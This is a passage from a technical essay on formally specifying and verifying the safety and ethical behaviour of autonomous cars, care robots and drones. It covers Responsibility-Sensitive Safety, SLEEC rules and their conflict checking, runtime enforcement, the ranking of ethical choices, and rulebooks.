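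The parameter a_front also determines who is to blame. While the distance is unsafe, RSS requires the front car to brake no harder than a_front. If a_front is 6 m/s², a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a child violates her duty towards the car behind, and she is responsible under the model for the resulting crash. If a_front is 8 m/s², she has done nothing wrong, and the car behind must leave enough room. But a higher value requires longer gaps between cars. As a_front increases without limit, the safe distance approaches 81.5 m, the distance required behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters.

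### Proof and blame

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance is less than d_min. The rear car must then make a proper response, which means accelerating at no more than a_acc during the response time and then braking at a rate of at least a_rear until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the situation is dangerous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, describes RSS as a control envelope because a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the car's planner works, as long as something enforces the proper response.

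The proof moves from one safe moment to the next. The distance is safe when the rear car sets off. The situation must become dangerous before any collision, and at the moment it does, the distance is just enough for the proper response to prevent one. The car continues the response until the distance is safe or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it waits until the distance is safe. The car therefore reaches another safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies again. The invariant is that the distance is safe or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began in time.

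In traffic, each car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for every other car and obeys the strictest. This works only if the limits never contradict one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. They left this duty out because it could conflict with braking for the car ahead, and the proof would then have to consider all the cars together. The duties RSS places on drivers therefore depend partly on what is easy to prove.

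"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that no collisions occur if every road user responds properly. It therefore holds anyone in a collision who failed to respond properly responsible for it. Under its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car may approach a crossing at normal speed while the pedestrian light is red. If a pedestrian then steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, though it must still take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. A car that follows these rules complies with RSS even if the pedestrian dies, so RSS can't stand in for "do no harm" without a further argument that such a death is acceptable.

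Sometimes nobody in the collision is to blame. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car that the driver behind could not have seen. If he hits it, he isn't responsible, because he was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules, but she wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave responsibility unclear in this case.

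### Objections from physics

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines in detail the world model that the RSS proof depends on. Intel, which was testing RSS with Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast, so the paper's objections come from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

They found that the formula can miss a collision if the rear car has better brakes than the front car. It compares only the places where the cars stop, and the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the front car can brake harder. With the same speeds, response time and acceleration as before, but with the rear car braking at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 m. However, during the one-second response time the rear car travels 21 m and the front car only 18 m, so they collide before the rear car begins to brake. The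 corrected formula by Koopman and colleagues gives 7.5 m.

Their other objections concern the formula's inputs. Braking depends on the tyres, the slope and curve of the road, and the strip of road under each wheel. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind is on ice slightly to one side. The front car's owner may have fitted better brakes, and a puddle may have weakened the rear car's. Some events violate the assumptions completely, such as a boulder falling onto the road and stopping the front car faster than any brakes could, or a car sliding backwards down an icy hill.

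Assuming the worst case makes the rule impractical. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on the braking ranges. A typical value for dry roads is about 40 m. The longest distance applies to a car on ice behind one with excellent grip, and other drivers would not tolerate such a gap in good weather.

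Koopman and colleagues instead propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many narrow regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving safety separately for each. The car uses sensors, maps and weather reports to identify which region it is in. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, the car switches to a region in which a child may follow and slows almost to a halt. This separates the proof, which covers driving within a region, from the uncertainty about whether the car has identified the region correctly.

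Later work by logicians identified further assumptions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that a proper response prevents collisions only while other vehicles stay within a prescribed range of behaviour, and that the calculation needs a "no comet" assumption that none of the stated RSS principles covers. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) similarly notes that preserving the safety condition requires constraints on all traffic participants, not only on the car being verified.

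These assumptions affect how standards could use the model. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that the car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and software bugs, but that no standard covered whether a correctly working car makes safe driving decisions. They proposed RSS to fill that gap. Koopman and colleagues thought RSS could support the then-new ISO 21448, under which manufacturers work to enlarge the set of situations they know to be safe, but also called for more work with governments and standards bodies on how to balance safety against practical driving. If a standard adopted the formula without setting values for its parameters, each manufacturer would choose that balance itself.

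### Replacing "never" with a probability

If W might be false, nobody can prove that harm will never happen. Engineers can instead limit its probability, for example by requiring that the probability of reaching V within an hour be at most 10⁻⁹. Such a requirement is no longer a safety property, because no single trace can violate it; even a fatal crash in the first hour is compatible with a probability of one in a billion. The limit also needs a time period, because harm is certain to happen eventually if its chance in each hour never falls below some fixed positive number, however small.

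Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a target of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour of driving. They put the rate for human drivers at 10⁻⁶ and assumed society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. If a million cars each drive an hour a day, the human rate means about one death a day, and the target means about one every three years. The target is a company's estimate of what the public will accept, but regulators and the people exposed to the risk should decide what is tolerable. A single average also doesn't show how the deaths are divided between passengers and pedestrians.

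Testing can hardly confirm such a small number. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore rely on proof for the car's decisions and on data for its sensors. They expect to need only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving if at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. This estimate assumes that nothing causes the systems to fail together. If each then misses an object once in 100,000 times, both miss it once in 10 billion times. The wet runway broke this assumption, because water under the wheels can suppress both the weight signal and the wheel spin.

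Errors in the world model also add up over time. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The probability that it stays right for n steps is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 0.37 after 1000 steps, which a controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches in 100 seconds. The same calculation applies to a car that must identify its region correctly at each step, or to a learned classifier that decides which states count as harmful.

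The figure of 0.37 is a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, so the actual rate of harm may be well below 63%. Most errors in a world model hurt nobody, since a misjudged distance matters only when someone is close. But the proof treats every error as potentially harmful, so stronger guarantees require a very small ε. A guarantee of 99% over 1000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, at ten steps a second, requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, unless engineers can also show that most errors are harmless.

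A calculated probability can also be wrong because of what it omits. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The system for removing smoke didn't work, because the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered it. Dobbe similarly objects to relying on low probabilities alone, because a single number can cover many dangerous situations that no one has described. He recommends stating the safety constraints explicitly and adding fail-safe mechanisms for when the AI model is wrong. For the care robot, this could mean a padded tray and a motor too weak to break a wrist, which would protect the woman even when the sensor misses her sleeve.

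## Turning principles into checkable rules with exceptions

A padded tray protects the woman whatever she wants, but many of a care robot's duties depend on her wishes. If she falls, the robot should call for help. Perhaps it shouldn't if she tells it not to, and perhaps it should anyway if the kitchen is on fire. People usually state such duties as a rule with exceptions. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have developed a method for turning principles into rules of this kind, called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, and checking them by machine.

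### From a principle to a rule

The method began with Townsend and colleagues (2022). As Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, describe it, people choose principles, list what the robot can do, draft a rule, and refine it until they find no more conflicts. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, extend this to the whole development of a robot. Their example is a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The process runs as follows:

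1. List the robot's capabilities. Some are events, which happen at an instant, such as HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport. Others are measures, values that the robot can look up, such as humanAssents, which is true if the person agrees to a call.
2. Choose the principles that apply, such as beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for autonomy.
3. Find a proxy for each principle, something the robot can measure or do that stands in for the abstract value. Assent stands in for autonomy, and the robot can check it by speech recognition.
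4. Write the rules in terms of the events and measures.
5. Check the rules for conflicts and other faults.
6. Build the rules into the robot, both in its training data and as guardrails, programs that constrain it while it runs.
7. Verify that a model of the robot obeys the rules.

A later step can send people back to an earlier one. For example, a camera that detects falls raises a question of privacy, and a duty of care may require an unplanned phone link. If people can't agree on the rules, or the rules require a capability that nobody can build, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

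Every rule has the same form, with the optional parts in brackets:

`when trigger [and condition] then response [within time] [unless condition [then other response]]`

The "unless" part is a defeater, a stated exception that cancels or replaces what the rule requires. If it names another response, the robot owes that response instead. If it names none, the rule doesn't apply. Three rules for the care robot, taken apart into their pieces, are:

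| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser, at most 10 minutes later | If userOccupied is true, RemindLater instead |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport, at most 2 minutes later | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport, at most 4 minutes later | If humanAssents is false, a ban on CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

### The smoke alarm and the refusal

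Suppose the woman falls at 12:00 and refuses a call. R3 forbids the call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, R2 requires the call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the two rules.

Calinescu and colleagues propose to remove the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. They give its original length as three minutes in the text but four in the table. They also say the rules conflict if the alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall, which is too wide a window for either length. With a four-minute ban, if the alarm goes off at 12:03, the robot can still obey both rules by calling between 12:04 and 12:05. The rules conflict only if the alarm goes off by 12:02.

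If the fall comes before the alarm, a one-minute ban means the robot can always wait for the ban to end and still meet R2's deadline. If the alarm comes first, the conflict can still occur. Suppose the alarm goes off at 12:00, so the robot has until 12:02 to call. If it hasn't called when the woman falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help, the ban lasts until 12:02:30, which is past the deadline.

Requiring the robot to call as soon as the alarm sounds would fix this case but bring back the first one, because an alarm 30 seconds after a refusal would require a call during the ban. It is better to count a refusal only if no smoke alarm has gone off in the previous two minutes. Rewording the rules resolves this conflict, but some conflicts can't be resolved that way.

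### The woman who cannot answer

R3 also fails when a woman is unconscious. She can't assent, so humanAssents is false and her silence counts as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the rules allow no trace in which the robot calls for help when a person on the floor is unresponsive.

That is slightly too strong. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the meaning of the rule language exactly, and under that definition a ban covers only its stated period. The rules would therefore allow a call in the fifth minute but not require it. For the first four minutes, R3 forbids the robot from helping someone who may be dying.

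The repair needs a capability the robot didn't have. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, userResponsive, which the robot could obtain by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. The new rule, R3′, keeps the four-minute deadline for the call. Its exception applies only when humanAssents is false and userResponsive is true, and the ban then lasts one minute.

| Woman on the floor | Under R3 | Under R3′ |
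|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Refuses | No call for 4 minutes, then neither required nor forbidden | No call for 1 minute, then neither required nor forbidden |
| Doesn't respond | Same as refusing | Call within 4 minutes |

### What is left of autonomy

R3′ clearly serves the unconscious woman better, but it is less clear what it does for the woman who refuses. A robot that phones for an ambulance after 61 seconds, while she is still telling it not to, obeys the rule. So does a robot that never calls, even if she is still on the floor the next morning, because the defeater has replaced the four-minute duty. Respect for autonomy has become a one-minute pause, and its length comes from the deadline for fires rather than from any decision about how long a refusal should count.

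Her situation can also change after the robot has asked. In Feng and colleagues' definition, a rule's conditions refer to the moment of the trigger, so if the woman refuses at first and loses consciousness two minutes later, R3′ still doesn't require a call. The rule would protect her if the fall detector reported the fall again, because the robot would then recheck her responses. But if the detector repeated its report every 30 seconds, each refusal would renew the ban, so the ban would never lapse and the conflict with the smoke alarm would return. How strongly the rule protects her refusal therefore depends on how often a sensor sends a message, which the ethicists and lawyers would probably not expect to review.

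Calinescu and colleagues recognize a related difficulty, that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot updates its sensors in fractions of a second. The proxy humanAssents also records only a yes or a no, not whether the woman understood the question, which matters because this robot is for people with cognitive impairments.

The paper's prose description of the guardrail for R3′ again differs from the rule. As described, the guardrail "prevents CallEmergencySupport unless humanAssents holds", except when something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. Read literally, this blocks the call for an unconscious woman, whom R3′ was meant to protect. It also has no time limit, and it ranks the fire above the refusal, which the written rules don't do. The sentence may be only a loose summary, but an engineer who built the guardrail from it would undo the repair, and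 checking the written rules wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### The logic of "unless"

Troquard and colleagues argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" commits the speaker only to the robot opening them if she is not undressed. Listeners may infer that the robot keeps them closed if she is undressed, but that is not part of the sentence's meaning. Similarly, a speaker can say that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add that she might join remotely from there. The two statements are consistent, so the first can't mean that being in Rome keeps Ana away.

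They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ. This is equivalent to "φ or ψ", so, oddly, φ and ψ can be swapped without changing the meaning. SLEEC rules avoid ambiguity about the exceptional case by stating what happens in it. "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" becomes (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ), in which φ and ψ can't be swapped.

A longer rule from Townsend and colleagues concerns a nursing home. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard and colleagues translate this into three conditionals:

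- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

In general, let C₀ be the trigger, C₁ to Cₙ the exceptions in order, and O₀ to Oₙ the matching obligations. The robot has obligation Oᵢ if C₀ to Cᵢ all hold and Cᵢ₊₁ doesn't, and obligation Oₙ if all the conditions hold. An ordinary logic program can compute the obligations from what the robot senses. Deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, as is checking a plan against Lindner's "do no harm" principle.

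The translation treats "ought to open" and "ought to keep closed" as two unrelated symbols. If two rules imposed both duties at once, no contradiction would follow until someone added that the duties exclude each other.

On this reading, a later exception counts only if every earlier one holds as well. Calinescu and colleagues read a list of exceptions differently. For them the outermost condition that holds decides the response, and on the natural reading that is the last one written. The two readings agree about the curtains but can disagree elsewhere. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, adopt the first reading for a robot that coaches diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of their rules, slightly shortened, is:

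- If the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless he did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage him,
- unless he has already had encouragement, in which case ask him what he wants to do,
- unless the exercises have caused him physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

Suppose a patient finishes all his repetitions and hurts his knee on the last one. The first exception doesn't hold, so the later ones don't count, and the robot shows him the next exercise. If the last true condition decided the outcome instead, the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt a session because a patient lacked motivation, and they say that severe physical problems belong in the robot's ordinary control program. That division may be sensible, but a nurse who read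 the rule in English would probably expect it to cover a knee injury.

### Checking two rules, or all of them

The conflict between R2 and R3 is easy to find among three rules but much harder among forty. The two automatic methods for step 5 detect different faults.

The first approach uses process algebra, a mathematical notation for systems that perform events in sequence and in parallel. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) models both rules and robots in tock-CSP, a process algebra with a special event, tock, that marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule becomes a process, and a model checker compares the rules two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

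Comparing rules in pairs misses faults that involve three rules. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the first rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. The second requires it to signal immediately that it will open them, with the same exception, and the third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

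Feng and colleagues' method handles the whole rule set at once. It translates the rules into a logical formula about events and when they happen, and a program called a satisfiability checker looks for a trace that makes the formula true. The rule set thus defines a property, and each fault can be described by which traces that property allows. They tried the method on nine systems, including the care robot, with 233 rules in total.

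| Fault | Definition | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | No allowed trace ever triggers the rule | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | After some history in which nobody has broken a rule, every continuation breaks one | 20 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule allows no new traces | 8 |
| Over-restriction | No allowed trace contains a behaviour that people have listed as necessary | 2 |
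| Insufficiency | Some allowed trace contains a behaviour that people have listed as a concern | 38 |

The fire that breaks out just before a fall belongs in the second row, because a robot that hasn't yet called has broken no rule when the woman refuses. Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restriction with a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay with the woman for half an hour.

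When the checker finds no suitable trace, it produces a proof that none exists, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible. When it finds one, people can see from the trace what their rules allow. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version of the tool that lets people write the rules, choose a check and see the diagnosis in one place. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar aid for the pairwise method, in which a language model helps people understand and resolve the faults.

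Finding the problems in the last two rows of the table depends more on people. A checker can find a conflict from the rules alone, but it can find over-restriction or insufficiency only for behaviours that somebody has thought to list. Once someone had asked about the unconscious woman, it could show that R3 leaves her without help. Feng and colleagues report that people sometimes debated at length whether a behaviour, such as a patient disconnecting the sensors that track his health, was a concern. The same people dismissed six further insufficiency warnings as spurious, and Feng and colleagues attribute these warnings to concerns written too generally.

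### How well the checks worked

The people who wrote the rules included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, so the tool found faults they had missed. Checking each system took less than a minute on a laptop. The care robot had 39 rules and three conflicts. The driver-attention monitor had eight conflicts and both cases of over-restriction, which prevented it from achieving two of its main purposes.

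Every conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the system, which explains why readers overlook the conflicts. People added a rule in about 60% of repairs, refined one in 23%, and rarely deleted or merged any.

The numbers have some weaknesses. The counts by type add up to 68 faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. Nobody planted known faults to see how many the tool would miss, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some. It detects a conflict when bans cover the whole period in which the robot must act, but it doesn't check for conflicts that arise through a chain of other rules. The study shows fairly convincingly that the tool finds real faults quickly, but it can't show that a rule set is free of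 them in the sense that matters to the woman, because that depends on the list of concerns. Calinescu and colleagues note that there is no criterion for when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient, and they call this an open problem.

### Help that comes too late

The robot may not follow the rules even if they are consistent, so in step 7 Getir Yaman and colleagues compare them with a model of its behaviour, drawn as a diagram in the RoboChart language. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP so that a model checker can compare it directly with the rules. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents the tools for this. The comparison must treat measures differently from actions. For example, a rule about high temperature doesn't require the robot to have a thermometer, since it might get the reading from the house.

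Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which engineers have accidentally told the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. Checked against R3, the design fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample. With each tock counted as a minute, the trace runs as follows:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | Meal time arrives, the woman isn't occupied, and the robot informs her |
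| 0 | The robot starts fetching ingredients, and she falls |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The robot registers that she agrees to a call, and makes it |

Five minutes pass between the fall and the call, and the rule allows four. Because the rule has a deadline, it is a safety property, and this finite trace is enough to prove the breach. The robot also asks the woman whether she wants help only at the end, although her answer determines what it should have done from the start. R3′ would reject the same trace, since she agrees to the call.

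Once the engineers have corrected the model, existing tools can generate the robot's program from it. But if the speech recognizer mistakes "yes" for "no", the robot can satisfy R3′ and still leave her on the floor.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Engineers can also leave the robot's own program alone and add a second program that applies the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues built such an enforcer, which collects sensor readings, converts them into the conditions that appear in the rules, and works out which obligations apply. It then sends these obligations to the robot as tasks that override whatever the robot had planned. Unlike a monitor that can only halt a program, the enforcer can make the robot act, and engineers can change the rules without changing the rest of the software.

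Four researchers who have published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rehabilitation robot's nine rules in interviews. De Sanctis and colleagues then tested the enforcer in 750 randomly generated situations. It produced the expected obligations in all of them, which is evidence that the software applies the rules as written. But the team derived the expected obligations from the same rules, with the same reading of "unless", so showing the next exercise to the patient with the injured knee would count as correct.

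De Sanctis and colleagues' account of what the enforcer achieves has a similar limit. They call a state "ethics-respectful" if it triggers no rules, assuming the rules cover every relevant principle. A patient who is ready for training triggers a rule, because the robot must greet him and start the session, so this ordinary moment counts as "ethics-critical" until the robot does both. They classify a system whose rules have a gap as "ethics-disregarding", but the enforcer can't detect the gap because it evaluates only the rules it has.

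The enforcer is fast enough for a care robot. The robot received the obligation 76 milliseconds on average after the simulated conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Rule evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which matters only for rule sets far larger than this one. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the training rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype doesn't yet implement time limits. It therefore couldn't enforce R3′, which consists mainly of a one-minute limit and a four-minute limit.

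The 76 milliseconds end when the robot receives the obligation. De Sanctis and colleagues note that the robot must then reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing, and their measurements don't include that delay. In the pasta counterexample, the robot registered the fall immediately but took three minutes to abandon the ingredients.

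## When prohibitions conflict or have already been broken

Better wording can prevent contradictory duties when a smoke alarm and a refusal coincide, but sometimes the situation leaves no compliant option. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Turning left risks hitting the runway lights, and turning right risks hitting a member of the airport staff who has strayed onto the field. Either turn may also damage the unmanned aircraft.

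Suppose the specification is a flat list of four safety properties: never hit an aircraft, never hit a person, never hit airport equipment and never damage yourself. If the brakes fail and every risk comes true, no run can satisfy all four, so the specification is unsatisfiable and a model checker rejects every possible controller. It rejects a controller that breaks a lamp just as it rejects one that kills the worker, so its result gives no reason to prefer the first. If engineers assume in the world model that brakes never fail, the proof might succeed, but it would not cover the case in which the aircraft most needs guidance.

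### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty norm applies only after someone has broken another norm. For example, a care robot must not spill the tea, but if it does, it must mop the floor within five minutes.

In a flat list, the rule that the robot must mop up spilled tea has no effect, because a run without spills never triggers it. The two rules together allow exactly the same traces as the ban on spilling alone, so the mopping rule is redundant under the definition Feng and colleagues use. But it is the only rule the robot can still follow once there is tea on the floor. An engineer can preserve it by verifying the two properties separately, so that the checker tests the mopping rule on every run the robot can produce, including those with spills.

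Contrary-to-duty norms also cause trouble in deontic logic. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that amounts to four statements:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Rewriting the second statement as "if he goes, he ought to tell them" avoids the contradiction. In ordinary logic, however, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the rewritten statement follows from the fourth and adds nothing. Rewriting the third statement in the form of the original second one also avoids the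 contradiction, but the third then follows from the first.

The formula G ¬V, which requires that the violation constant V never be true, avoids the contradiction but does not distinguish worse violations from lesser ones. The man complies only if he goes and tells his neighbours. V is true if he goes unannounced, if he stays at home and says nothing, or if he stays at home after promising to come. The last is clearly the worst, since the neighbours may turn down other help while they wait for him. G ¬V is false in all three cases, and once he has failed to go, nothing he does can make it true again. Ranking silence above a false promise requires a specification that compares violations.

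### Choosing the least bad plan

Dennis and colleagues make such comparisons by ranking ethical concerns. In their general ranking, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property. They translate these into specific concerns for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is harmless in the air. Unlike contrary-to-duty norms, these concerns all apply at the same time, whether or not the aircraft has already breached one.

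Each concern has a number, and a higher number means a more serious breach. To compare two plans, the agent, the program that makes the aircraft's decisions, looks first at the most serious concern that each might breach. If these have the same rank, it compares how many concerns of that rank each plan might breach, and then moves down to the next rank. Dennis and colleagues applied this to three scenarios, which they developed with a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot:

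| Scenario | Plan | Ranks of possible breaches | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | Turn left, towards the lights | 2, 1 | Chosen |
| | Turn right, towards the worker | 3, 1 | |
| | Continue towards the manned aircraft | 4 | |
| Fuel runs low | Land in a field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | |
| | Land in a field with people | 5, 2 | |
| | Land on an empty public road | 4, 2 | Chosen |
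| Another aircraft approaches head-on | Turn left | 2 | Tried first |
| | Return to base | 4 | Tried second |
| | Make an emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 | |

In the third scenario, the agent first turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft keeps approaching. The agent has no lawful plan left, so it requests alternatives from a planner. It then turns left, which breaks the rules. The other aircraft matches that turn too, so the agent returns to base, which works.

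Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker only on this scenario. In their model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any time, and each plan could succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one per concern, in 21 to 25 seconds each, over 54 states. Under each property, if the chosen plan may breach the concern, then every untried plan may breach that concern or one at least as serious.

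Whether a plan is the least bad one available would normally be a relational property, because it depends on runs that never happened. Dennis and colleagues avoided this by storing the available plans and their possible breaches among the agent's beliefs. A single state then contains everything needed for the comparison, so the requirement becomes an ordinary invariant, though one about what the agent believes.

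The four properties are also slightly weaker than "the agent picks the least bad plan". They would still hold if, after turning left failed, the agent chose the emergency landing over returning to base. Both plans risk a collision with another aircraft, and the properties do not account for the landing's two additional breaches. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice.

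The later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), qualifies its guarantee, stating that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". In the earlier prototype, both the available plans and the beliefs about them came from planners written by hand for each scenario. If the planner had not detected the worker on the right, the agent could have hit him without violating the property. The method also does not account for how badly a plan breaches a concern, so scratching one lamp counts the same as demolishing a row of them.

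The guarantee therefore changes from doing no harm to never risking a higher-ranked breach when the aircraft believes an untried plan risks only lower-ranked ones.

### Rules that measure how much

A method from the self-driving car company nuTonomy takes the size of a breach into account. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that gives each possible trajectory a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A trajectory includes the movements of everyone on the road. The method rules out no trajectory in advance, because the car must act even when every option is terrible.

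One recommendation is to score violations by severity, so that the scores are still useful when the car must break a rule. If a speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, a car that has to exceed the limit for a second gets the same score if it exceeds it for an hour. Scoring the time spent above the limit fixes this. For collisions with people, the suggested score is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

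A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). So x may break a rule more than y does only if it breaks a more important rule less than y does.

Suppose a car comes upon a stationary van. The rulebook ranks a collision rule above both a lane rule and a comfort rule, and it doesn't rank those two against each other. The invented scores are:

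| Trajectory | Collision: impact speed, m/s | Lane: seconds over the line | Comfort: braking beyond a gentle limit, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake gently in lane | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: steer briefly round the van | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C: brake hard in lane | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D: steer round the van and return late | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A does best on lane and comfort, but the other three beat it because they avoid the collision. B beats D because it spends less time over the line and is equally comfortable. B and C are not comparable, because B is more comfortable and C stays in its lane, so either is acceptable under the rulebook. The car chooses C if the manufacturer ranks lane above comfort, and B if the manufacturer ranks comfort above lane.

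If every trajectory hit the van, G ¬collision would rule them all out, but the rulebook would still rank an impact at 3 m/s as better than one at 5 m/s. This would hold however long the car had to stay on the wrong side of the road to achieve the slower impact, because no breach of a lower-ranked rule, however large, outweighs even a small breach of a higher-ranked one. A collision rule that ignored the risk to oncoming traffic could therefore lead to a dangerous choice.

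Censi and colleagues prove that three changes preserve every strict preference in the original rulebook: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could fix the most important rules and leave manufacturers to add detail. But a rulebook is only a specification, and the paper treats the planner that applies it as a black box. A planner that works correctly guarantees that none of the trajectories it considered was better than the one it chose.

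In one experiment, changing how collisions were ranked changed which vehicle the car hit. Censi and colleagues gave the planner of a Renault Zoe false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

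Under the second rulebook, the car will accept a faster impact to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues say that this rulebook captures the idea of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model in which a self-driving car must never cause an accident. Both rulebooks give the car a precise instruction, but the company's choice between them might matter a great deal to a person in one of the other vehicles.

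### Supervising a learning agent

Ranking plans is harder when a program learns its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward, so no programmer writes its plans in advance. Neufeld and colleagues added a normative supervisor, a separate program that checks the agent's behaviour against explicit norms. They wrote the norms in defeasible deontic logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception defeats it, and checked compliance with the theorem prover SPINdle.

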